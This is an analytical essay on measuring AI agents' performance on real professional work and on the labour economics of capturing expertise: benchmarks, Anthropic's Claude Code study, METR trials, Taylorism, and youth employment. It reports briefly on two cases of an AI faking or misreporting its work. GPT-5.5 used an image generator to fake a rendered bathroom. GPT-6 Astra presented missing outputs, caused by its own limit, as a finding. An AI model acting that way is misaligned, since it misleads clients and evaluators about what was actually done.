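Part of the rise comes from giving the agents more time, more software and a larger computing budget. In the first evaluations, they had an hour and up to $30 of computing for each project, with little of the relevant software installed. They now get up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. The budget is $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

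Scale AI also reports that evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Because almost all the projects failed, this figure doesn't establish that evaluators agree about which work is acceptable. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models. The two in the title roughly tie at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but on Epoch's tasks Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No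 model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

There were no passes, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. It had dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

### Why the scores differ

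| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Experts wrote them | Mostly past freelance jobs | Epoch staff's regular work |
| Context | The task supplies what the agent needs, apart from web research | The task supplies what the agent needs | The agent has to gather context itself |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | Images, video, audio and 3D models | Research plans, analyses and graphics |
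| Standard for success | An expert likes it at least as much as a professional's version | A reasonable client would accept it, and it is as good as the freelancer's | It meets every criterion for an employee's work |
| Recent top result | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) | No task passed; about 82% of criteria met (Fable 5.2) |

Missing context may explain some of the difference between GDPval and Epoch's test. An Epoch employee already knows how the organisation works, whereas a model has to find out. APEX-Agents, another test from Mercor, puts the relevant documents among files from unrelated clients and projects. Its tasks take experts only about two hours, yet the top score in February was 30%. Mercor also used language models to make the tasks harder, so the unrelated files may not be the main cause of the low scores.

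Models do much worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. Missing context can't explain the gap, because both benchmarks give the agent the information it needs. Brand and Burnham point to the length of the Index's projects and to models' weakness with images, video and sound. The second explanation looks more likely, since the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer.

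The way graders count success makes a large difference too. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet 82% of the criteria on average, but the chance of meeting all 20 is

0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02

So it would complete about one task in fifty to the full standard. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the example shows that a model can look nearly as good as an employee by one measure and useless as a replacement by the other. An 82% on Epoch's test and an 85% on GDPval are therefore barely comparable.

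Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could satisfy a rubric and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. A lawyer writing a rubric for a memo has the same problem. So the researchers asked people to judge the whole result instead.

Replacing human evaluators with an AI judge hasn't worked so far. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.3%. For one job, which included redesigning a bathroom, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake the picture of the finished room. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which current agents do badly.

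GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also give the agent a single set of instructions, and the agent can't ask questions. The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that depend on talking to the client, including tutoring and customer service, two of the occupations where researchers have tested what a model can learn from conversations.

### What users add in Claude Code

Outside such tests, people usually work with an agent and correct it as they go, so the result also depends on what they know. Anthropic studied this in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, not a researcher, read the transcripts and sorted each session by the kind of work, the user's expertise and the outcome.

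The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and who made each one. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. For example, the accountant makes a planning decision when she insists that the parts of a split payment agree to the penny, and the system makes an execution decision when it chooses how the script will search for those parts. The percentages count every decision equally, so they don't show whose decisions mattered most.

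About a quarter of sessions were for writing something new, another quarter were for fixing something broken, and the rest were for running software, planning, analysing data or writing documents. Repairs fell from 33% of sessions to 19% over the seven months, while data analysis and document writing together doubled to about 20%. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace. These estimates, which Anthropic calls coarse, rose by 27% on average.

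A typical session had about four prompts. Each prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the work. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the actions and 13% to the output. Over all four steps, that is about 41% more actions and 63% more text, compared with 140% and more than 400% before the adjustment.

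Users with more expertise also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if the model rated the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained at least one concrete sign of this, such as passing tests, saved code or explicit confirmation from the user. A session "hit trouble" if it contained clear evidence of failure, such as an error, repeated attempts or user frustration.

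| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% from intermediate level up |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% from intermediate level up |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% from intermediate level up |
| Failed after hitting trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% for everyone else |

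These rates come from comparing sessions that were alike in kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and whether the user worked in software.

The user's occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. They reached at least partial success 89% of the time, compared with 88% for everyone else. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at delegating, or may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

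### Rating expertise and success from one transcript

The study's most serious weakness is that the same kind of model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was what the user asked Claude to verify, and one sign of success was a passing test. A user who asks for tests can therefore look both more expert and more successful, even if the work is no better.

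Suppose novices and experts both succeed in half their sessions, but 30% of the novices' successes leave hard evidence and 60% of the experts' do. Verified success would then be 15% for novices and 30% for experts, which is about the gap Anthropic found, even though both groups succeed equally often. The figures for partial success are less exposed to this problem because they don't require hard evidence, and novices still do worse on them. But those figures depend on a model's overall impression, and the model may rate a session higher when the user's instructions are precise and confident.

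A session that goes badly could also lower the user's expertise rating, because the user may become vague and Claude may correct them more often. Anthropic could reduce this problem by rating expertise from the first message alone, which the user writes before the work begins.

Nobody checked what happened after the sessions, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone used the code. The accountant's thanks for the script that later failed might well have counted as hard evidence of success, while a user who knew enough to reject the script would have looked less successful.

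Most of the gain from expertise comes by the intermediate level. Anthropic takes this to mean that a working grasp of the subject is enough to get most of the benefit, which is plausible for jobs like reconciling accounts with a script. But an expert's extra knowledge may matter mainly for faults that appear later, which the study would not detect.

Models can rate a person's expertise from a transcript, which suggests that people leave signs of it in what they type. Developers could use these ratings to choose which chats to train on, so that a model copies mostly skilled workers. But recognising an expert is much easier than doing the expert's work. A model might detect that a user's instructions are exact without understanding why they are right.

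Anthropic compared its ratings with software logs and with a stronger model's judgements, but not with a separate test of what users knew. The models' poor results in the Slack study are a good reason to check the ratings against such a test, though they don't refute the ratings, because the two studies measured different things.

Anthropic concludes that coding agents aren't substituting for domain expertise. But its results on occupation suggest that they do substitute for programming expertise, since people outside software now get working code almost as often as programmers do. It remains to be seen whether the same will happen to accounting knowledge. Anthropic says that if experts' advantage shrank over time, that would suggest models had begun to supply the judgement themselves.

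### METR's trials with experienced developers

Anthropic's study has no sessions without AI, so it can't show who gains most from AI. Experts might succeed more often than beginners and still gain less, as the best customer support workers did. Measuring the gain requires a trial in which people do some of their work without AI.

METR ran a randomized trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. METR listed several likely causes, including unreliable AI output, the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, and unwritten context that the AI didn't have, which fits Naur's account of what programmers know. Most of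 the developers used models from early 2025, so the slowdown reflects the AI of that time. Their mistaken belief that AI had saved them time is still a reason for caution about counting a user's approval as success.

METR began a larger trial that August and reported on it in February 2026. Ten of the original developers returned and took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while 47 new participants took an estimated 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included a slowdown of up to 9%.

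Better tools probably explain part of the change, but METR had little confidence in the new estimates. By then, many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some declined to join, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Suppose AI would halve a developer's time on three tasks out of ten and make no difference to the other seven. If she withholds those three, the trial will show no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once. It thought the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates and decided to redesign the experiment.

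### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations.

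There is good evidence that AI models do better when work is easy to check or clearly defined than when it requires judgement. Models have proved famous conjectures in mathematics, where a computer can check every step and developers can train on the result. At Epoch, Hong and colleagues found models better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement. In Hong's November test, models doing research reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

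It's harder to show that the gap is growing. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work as a client would, rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. The score of Anthropic's leading model rose from 65% to about 82% between Epoch's October and November reports, which would be a rapid gain if the tasks and criteria stayed the same. Performance on verifiable work may have improved even faster, but there is no common scale for comparing a proof in Lean with an advertisement that a client likes.

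This argument often includes results on long tasks. METR's time-horizon tests estimate the length of software task that a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a person. Anthropic cites them as evidence that leading models can finish work that would take a person hours. This is evidence against the fear that an agent's small mistakes always compound until it fails. But a long task can have a definite answer, so success on one doesn't show that models are good at open-ended work. Time horizons are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and warned that the result depended heavily on METR's scoring judgements. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post.

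The distinction between verifiable and open-ended work also doesn't explain all the failures on the Remote Labor Index. A music transcription can be checked for correctness, yet the Center for AI Safety names transcribing music as a job that professionals do quickly and models still can't do. Models finish some digital art in minutes, even though nobody can prove that a picture is good.

### What was missing when the models failed

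A failed task may look like a lack of tacit knowledge when the agent only lacked a file. One way to tell is to supply what the agent may have lacked, one thing at a time. If it succeeds once it can open the right file or program, it lacked access. If it succeeds with notes on its earlier work, it lacked memory. If it succeeds when told to check its work, it had the knowledge but hadn't checked. A lack of tacit knowledge is a better explanation when the agent has everything the expert had, and plenty of time, but still can't identify what is wrong.

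Many early failures on the Remote Labor Index had ordinary causes. Scale AI found incomplete work in 35.7% of failed projects and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. Agents at the time also had no access to Photoshop, because they worked on a Linux computer that couldn't run it. In 14.8% of failures the work was inconsistent, for example when a house's design changed from one view to the next. Poor memory of earlier work could explain this, but so could an image generator that draws each view separately. The most common problem, found in 45.6% of failures, was amateurish work, a category that could cover any kind of missing skill.

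AI agents also do better work when they put more effort into checking and revising it. The Center for AI Safety now has a second agent criticise each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. Since this adds no knowledge from a human expert, the improvement shows that a model could already recognise some of the earlier mistakes.

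Other failures are closer to a lack of professional judgement. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, tested agents on 50 simulated tax jobs in *DAYJOB* (2026). In one, a client asks whether selling her flat in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. An agent correctly told her that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop satisfying it around the end of August 2027, which matters because sales are often delayed. The rule is in any tax guide, but the agent lacked the habit of checking what could go wrong for the client. A firm could still write down this particular check, by adding "mention any deadline that a delay would breach" to a checklist.

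In a similar example from Epoch, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would suspect the limit first, and could easily tell a beginner to do the same. But experts may not think to mention this until somebody makes the mistake, just as XCON's experts forgot to mention some of their rules.

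Epoch's graphics task is more likely to depend on tacit knowledge. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but it put so much information into its graphic that readers would have struggled to follow it. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. The designer had apparently learned how much to leave out by working with charts like those in the examples, and the model didn't pick this up from reading them. But reading examples during a task is different from training on thousands of them, so the failure doesn't show that the style can't be learned from records.

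In the November test, Hong found that models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model that can't tell which version is better won't improve its work by revising it for longer. More files or a better memory might not help much either. But Epoch's staff had written criteria that exposed the weaknesses in the models' work, so they could put at least part of their judgement into words.

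## Expertise as labour: control, pay and the training of juniors

Epoch's staff wrote down their standards because testing models was part of their job. Most professionals have less reason to write down theirs, since a model that learns their work could lower their pay or replace them.

Critics who call expertise a form of labour may mean that people become experts by doing the work, so an employer that gives beginners nothing to do will eventually run short of experts. They may mean that a workforce holds its expertise jointly, so no single member's records contain it. Or they may mean that managers who collect workers' expertise are also trying to control the workers.

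Suppose an accounting firm trains a model on its staff's reconciliations and lets it handle the routine ones. Trainees who never reconcile an account may not learn to spot an odd payment. The training records may leave out the fact that the accountants always check with a particular clerk before they query a supplier. The partners, who now know how long each reconciliation takes, can set a time limit for the ones staff still do and turn down requests for a pay rise. Better records might include the check with the clerk. But even if the model did the work perfectly, the trainees would still lack practice and the staff would still have less power.

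### From Taylor's stopwatches to AI

Sarah O'Connor, a *Financial Times* columnist, compares AI training with Frederick Winslow Taylor's factory studies in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026). In the early twentieth century, Taylor, an American engineer, sent people with stopwatches onto factory floors to time every stage of every job. He believed that workers had a "mass of rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge", passed on by word of mouth or picked up almost without noticing, and he wanted managers to codify it. Managers would then tell each worker what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Strikes broke out in workplaces that adopted his methods.

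Doctorow (2026), in *Taylorism and AI's shared sales-pitch*, is much harsher about Taylor. He writes that the observers never asked workers why they moved as they did, set impossible quotas, and prescribed movements that tired and injured people. While O'Connor describes Taylor as taking the workers' knowledge, Doctorow argues that he missed most of it and sold factory owners a feeling of control, leaving their businesses worse off. Doctorow gives no figures to support this. Both accounts could be partly right, because a stopwatch measures how long a movement takes but not what it is for. An observer could have timed the dishwasher's machine, for example, but might have had to ask him why he kept a pile of bulky pans beside it.

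Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, made Taylor central to *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that craft workers both plan a job and carry it out. Under Taylor's method, managers gather the planning knowledge and give workers only instructions. The workers then need less skill, which makes them cheaper and easier to replace.

Braverman's critics argued that he had mistaken managers' plans for what happened on the shop floor. Workers resisted, and many employers found it profitable to give skilled staff some discretion, a strategy the economist Andrew Friedman called "responsible autonomy". Recent evidence on AI doesn't fit Braverman's account very well either. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, users made most of the planning decisions and left most of the execution to the AI. Braverman described nearly the reverse, with managers taking planning away from workers, though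 this comparison applies only to people who still have their jobs.

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli connects this history to computing in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), where he argues that AI copies the organisation of labour rather than the brain. One of his main examples is Charles Babbage, who designed calculating engines in the nineteenth century to take over an existing division of labour. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had already divided the calculation of mathematical tables into steps so simple that people who could only add and subtract could do most of them.

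Pasquinelli's argument fits the customer support assistant quite well, since the employer had timed and scored its workers' chats before anyone trained a model on them. It fits less well when a model learns by practising against a test, since the task may be one that no workplace has ever organised, such as proving the Riemann Hypothesis.

### Machine tools that recorded machinists

David Noble's history *Forces of Production* (1984) describes several ways manufacturers could automate metal-cutting machines after the Second World War. One method, record-playback, closely resembles training a model on work traces. According to EBSCO, a machine recorded a worker's movements and then played them back, so a machinist could make the first part by hand and the machine could make the rest. The main alternative was numerical control, in which somebody worked out the movements from a drawing and gave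 them to the machine as numbers.

Manufacturers chose numerical control over equally promising methods partly because those methods left control of production with skilled workers, according to the publisher's summary of David Noble's *Forces of Production*. The summary says that numerical control took shape in a laboratory at MIT and that the US Air Force created the market for it. *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of course notes on Noble's work, reports that General Electric had the largest strike in its history in 1946, and that its managers saw record-playback as defective because it still required machinists to make the recordings. The military spent $62 million developing numerical control, which was at first too expensive for small firms.

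If Noble is right, managers turned down a system that could capture machinists' skill because it left them dependent on the machinists, which supports the claim that employers care about control as well as output. Record-playback also counts against the claim that nobody can capture such a skill, since it reproduced movements that a machinist might have been unable to describe. But it captured the skill in a very limited way, because a recording can't adjust to a blunt tool or harder metal, and each new part needed a new recording. A model trained on thousands of jobs might be able to adjust.

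Managers also had technical reasons for their choice. Noble acknowledged that early record-playback had shortcomings. It recovered a machinist's expertise, but a recording can only reproduce what the machinist is able to make, and the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated shapes. Numerical control could match a machinist's results and sometimes exceed them.

In letters to the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner and Fallows argued that the effect on workers was less bleak than Noble suggested. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, agreed that the aerospace industry had separated programming from cutting metal, but said that such large bureaucracies had fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines. Most were in small workshops that made parts to order, where he thought the machines increased workers' skill. Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, admired its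 history but was unconvinced that automation almost inevitably takes away workers' skills. Law and bargaining also make a difference. In Norway, according to the course notes, workers' rights laws required collaboration when computer-controlled machine tools arrived.

### What managers can own

In his essay on process knowledge, Doctorow argues that a workforce holds expertise jointly. In one of his examples, a worker at a chip factory has a batch of processors that fail at high speeds. If she knows enough about the customers' products, she can offer the batch to a customer that could run the chips more slowly, saving her employer millions. Doctorow writes that Apple did something similar when it designed a cheap laptop around chips that were headed for landfill.

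The worker's knowledge is valuable because it connects two companies, so it might not all be in either company's records. But everything in the example could be written down. An agent with access to the factory's test results and the customers' requirements might make the same match. The customers would have to share their requirements, which they may be willing to do with a person they trust but not with a supplier's software.

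Doctorow also argues that companies undervalue such knowledge because they can't sell it or list it as an asset, as they can with the patents and copyrights they make staff sign over. But if a whole team leaves, the patents lose much of their value because nobody is left who can use them. He says that even with instructions, a company couldn't make a vaccine without technicians who have spent years on similar projects. The failed attempts to build Collins's laser from journal articles make this plausible.

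Doctorow (2026) argues in *Swapping money for expertise* that employers had to pay experts to help build earlier AI systems, whereas systems that learn from data let employers try to do without them. This overstates the saving, because AI developers now spend large sums on expert graders.

In the same essay, Doctorow concedes that current AI can use relationships that people have observed but can't explain, much as doctors prescribe medicines without knowing why they work. This weakens his case against chatbots trained on what workers say and write, because some tacit knowledge is of this kind. An accountant, for example, may habitually query certain payments without being able to say why.

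### The step from "they want it" to "they can't have it"

Employers' motives don't determine what a model can learn, although arguments about control often conclude that managers can't capture the knowledge they want. An employer may want to weaken its staff and still end up with a model that does their work well.

An employer's motives can indirectly affect how well a system works. A manager who distrusts workers may not ask them the right questions, as when a chief executive planned a clinic without consulting the receptionist. A manager may also pay for a poor system because it promises control, which is how Doctorow explains employers' enthusiasm for both Taylor and AI. If so, companies' purchases of AI are weak evidence that it works. These are reasons to expect some employers to do the job badly, but a better employer could avoid these mistakes.

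Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, has reported success in capturing expert judgement, O'Connor writes in The Straits Times. It wanted a model to pick out information in news stories and financial documents that might matter to its investment decisions. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT were right only about half the time, and better instructions didn't help, because the experts couldn't put their most important judgements into words. Bridgewater then used its own experts and data to train a smaller model, which was right about 85% of the time.

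The result comes from the firm itself and covers one part of an analyst's work, but the experts' judgement was consistent enough for a model to learn a good deal of it from examples.

O'Connor argues from this that a company can't build such systems without its employees' consent and active collaboration, so people with hard-to-codify knowledge will have more bargaining power than they expect. Ford, she notes, rehired veteran engineers because its automated quality systems were performing poorly. The engineers were there to train the systems, though many people took their return as a victory for humans.

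Her argument is strongest when experts have to add something that the records lack, as they did at Bridgewater, and weaker when the job already produces the records. The company that built the customer support assistant trained it on past chats, so the workers did not have to demonstrate anything. An expert's bargaining power also depends on how many other people could supply the same knowledge, and on whether the expert has to supply it again when the work changes.

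Workers may also overestimate how safe their knowledge makes them. *I'm Not Just the Code that I Generate* draws on interviews held between 2022 and 2024 with 57 technology workers, in roles from software engineering to customer service. Most were confident that AI could not automate their own jobs. The study describes them as having tacit knowledge of their roles and being well placed to see AI's limits. They do know details that outsiders miss, but they were judging systems that are now at least two years old, and people have reason to hope that their own job is the exception.

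### Workers who keep their knowledge to themselves

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) tested whether people share less when they learn that records of their work can train AI. The researchers recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Everyone watched a two-minute video about AI doing office tasks. Half saw a version that also explained that AI can learn these tasks from recordings of workers.

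People who saw this explanation were less willing to record a demonstration of their skills, document their work in detail or accept more monitoring. They scored 35% higher than the other group on an index of withholding, which combined these answers with their willingness to share personal messages and AI prompts. They were also more likely to say that they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

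More than 80% of participants said they knew things about dealing with clients and managing projects that their employer's documents and training materials didn't cover, so they had knowledge they could withhold. About 60% had work-related information in their personal AI prompts.

What people do is stronger evidence than what they say they would do, so the researchers also studied an actual choice involving the participants' other source of income, answering surveys. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises a later version of the study, with 971 participants. Among those told that AI could learn from their survey answers, 41% turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past survey data, compared with 25% of those who weren't told.

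This is good evidence that some people will give up money to keep their data out of AI training. It doesn't show that they were protecting their bargaining position, because some may have objected for privacy reasons. Survey answers are also easier to withhold than work chats. A support worker can't stop typing to customers without losing her job, although she can leave out a useful trick or explain it to a colleague in person.

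Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025) describes a survey by Adaptavist, a technology consultancy, of 4,000 knowledge workers in four countries. The survey found that 35% were holding back knowledge to protect their jobs, and 38% were reluctant to train others in their own areas of strength. People have probably always done some of this, and the figures don't show how much of it AI has caused.

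### Paying for training data

Cullen and colleagues explain the withholding with a model of two periods. In the first, a worker's records train an AI system. In the second, she bargains over pay with an employer that now has the system. If she can produce θ, and the employer could produce α in her position without her, her wage in the second period is

wage = γ × (θ − α), or zero if α is larger than θ

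where γ is the share of the difference that she can bargain for. Suppose an accountant produces £400 of work a day and can bargain for half. Without AI, the employer would get nothing from her position if she left, so she earns £200. If a model trained on her records could produce £240, the employer would lose only £160 without her, and her wage falls to £80. She therefore has a reason to reveal less in the first period, even if that makes her less productive.

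Withholding can also harm the employer, which loses output now and gets a worse model later. If workers lose nothing by withholding, both sides can end up worse off than they would be without AI. An employer might then gain by promising not to train on its staff's data.

The researchers asked the people who had seen the explanation about three alternatives. One would ban the use of ordinary work data in AI development, another would let each worker sell her own data, and the third would let workers sell their data as a group. Individual ownership was the most popular, with about 70% in favour. But it may not help them much, as the accountant's case shows:

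| Who controls the data | What happens if talks fail | Each accountant's daily wage |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | It keeps the data of both accountants | £80 |
| Each accountant separately | It loses one accountant's data but keeps the other's | £80 |
| Both accountants together | It loses both accountants and all their data | £200 |

In the table, the two accountants are assumed to know the same things, so a model trained on either one's records is as good as one trained on both. Neither can charge anything for her data, because the employer can use her colleague's. If they bargain together, the employer can't use one accountant's data to avoid paying the other, and they would also share any extra output the AI system made possible.

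Actors have already won some control of this kind. In 2023, the Screen Actors Guild secured a contract that bars studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent. An accountants' agreement might be harder to enforce, because an employer could buy a model trained on other firms' records or pay outside experts to supply examples. The theoretical model also leaves out conflicts within the group, such as how to divide the money. If everyone gets an equal share, the accountant who solves the hardest problems gains little by recording how she solved them.

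### When good new solutions stop reaching the record

A model that learns from a workforce depends on people continuing to solve new problems. Suppose a software update causes a fault that no support worker has seen before. One worker finds a fix after an hour and explains it to the customer in her chat. A later version of the assistant learns the fix and suggests it to everyone. If the employer pays bonuses to its fastest workers, her hour of work has helped the colleagues she competes with. Next time she might explain the fix by telephone instead, and it would never reach the training data.

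Even a willing expert may have less to contribute if she relies on AI. In the customer support study, the best workers' results got slightly worse with the assistant. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models an economy in which people learn by doing their work and AI learns from records of that work. Using AI makes a worker more productive now but can slow her learning, which makes the records worse for everyone. Because this harm is shared, people use AI more than is best for the group. When the model is fitted to data, workers divide into a skilled group and a low-skilled group that depends entirely on AI. Even a planner who accounted for the damage to the records could not remove this low-skill trap.

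The danger is greatest when the workforce is the only source of new solutions, and smaller when a model can find fixes itself by practising on a copy of the software.

### Jobs for young workers

If AI can do what beginners do, employers may stop hiring them before anyone works out how to train their replacements. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The economists ranked occupations by how much language models could do or speed up their tasks, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, with June 2026.

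Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, with no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap.

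The gap came from reduced hiring, since young people in exposed jobs were not leaving or losing them at a higher rate. Employment declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people use it more to assist their own work.

Base pay changed little. Data & Society (2026), a research organisation, predicts that employers will use new definitions of skill to justify lower wages as occupations become training data. The pay records don't support this prediction, but they leave out bonuses and overtime, and wages can take years to adjust.

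Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge first, which would explain the difference between age groups. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes an earlier version of this hypothesis, in which AI replaces "book-learning" because of how developers train models, but may be less able to replace the tips and tricks that people learn from experience. On this hypothesis, young workers suffer first because they have more book-learning than experience to offer.

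The economists tested this by scoring how much each occupation relies on codified knowledge, measured mainly by the education it requires, and on tacit knowledge, measured mainly by the experience and on-the-job training it requires. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. After they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for codified knowledge was no longer statistically significant, but the one for tacit knowledge held.

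These measures can't show that AI is unable to learn tacit knowledge. A job that requires a degree may still take years of practice to do well. Employers cutting costs often stop hiring before they dismiss staff, which would protect experienced workers whatever AI can do. In the customer support study, which Brynjolfsson also led, AI seemed to pass some of the best workers' practices to beginners. If that happens widely, experience may protect workers only temporarily.

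### Evidence that points the other way

The employment gap could also have causes other than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and report how the gap changes when they adjust for other differences between occupations. These figures compare growth in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms in the sample since 2018:

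| Adjusted for | Shortfall in the most exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All of these | 8 |

The last figure could be due to chance, and the evidence for the one above it is weak. Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, but the reason is unclear. Something other than AI may have harmed young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may affect graduates most because it is good at what they studied, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

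The timing is also less clear-cut than the 19% figure suggests. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on other occupations by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points, nearly half of which only reversed that gain. The rest took them well below their position in 2018 and 2019. In another study, Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT existed.

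The American Community Survey, a large national survey, shows a smaller gap between 2022 and 2024 than the payroll records do, at 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, compared with 13.2. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI and the decline in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found a link to AI. Tucker also found similar patterns by age and industry in US government records.

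Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in Danish records that AI had almost no effect on pay or hours. In later work, cited in the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, they find that AI lets workers spend less time on some tasks and move to new ones. There is fairly good evidence that hiring of young people has weakened in American occupations exposed to AI, but there isn't good evidence of how much of the decline AI has caused.

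### Ide's model of lost apprenticeships

Beginners can lose out even if they all find jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each expert needs several novices to do routine tasks. A novice who works beside an expert picks up the expert's tacit knowledge and becomes equally skilled.

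Suppose there are 100 experts, ranked by skill, and 100 novices. If each expert needs five novices, the top 20 experts employ all the novices, and the other experts can't hire any at the going wage. Now suppose a machine takes over one novice's share of the work, so each expert needs only four. The top 20 experts then employ 80 novices, and the experts ranked 21 to 25 employ the other 20. Every novice still has a job, and output rises immediately, because the machine is faster than a novice and 25 experts are working instead of 20. But a fifth of the novices now learn from experts who previously weren't skilled enough to train anyone.

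In Ide's model, this also slows later growth. If there are N routine tasks and machines do I of them, each expert employs N − I novices. When skills follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far better than the rest, each generation's skill is a fixed multiple of the last:

growth factor per generation = (N − I)^(1/λ)

A larger λ means exceptional experts are rarer. With λ = 4, skill grows by about 50% per generation when each expert trains five novices, and by about 41% when each trains four.

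Novices who expect to earn more later might be willing to pay to train with a top expert. Ide assumes that they have no savings and can't borrow, because a bank can't verify or repossess tacit knowledge. They can pay only by working for low wages or none, and the machine has made their work less useful. The best experts therefore have too little reason to keep training them.

Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saves a top expert enough supervision time to run two projects instead of one, with four novices on each, she will train eight people instead of five. New technology can also create tasks that need more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the loss of training places better, but says there is little direct evidence on whether novices are moving to weaker mentors. Some reports suggest that graduates are taking jobs at middling firms that used to struggle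 to attract them.

The evidence that mentors matter is better. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues that used office closures and later return-to-office orders at a large company. Younger engineers who worked in the same place as experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. The assumption that novices inherit all of their mentor's skill is clearly unrealistic, but the problem arises as long as people learn more from better mentors.

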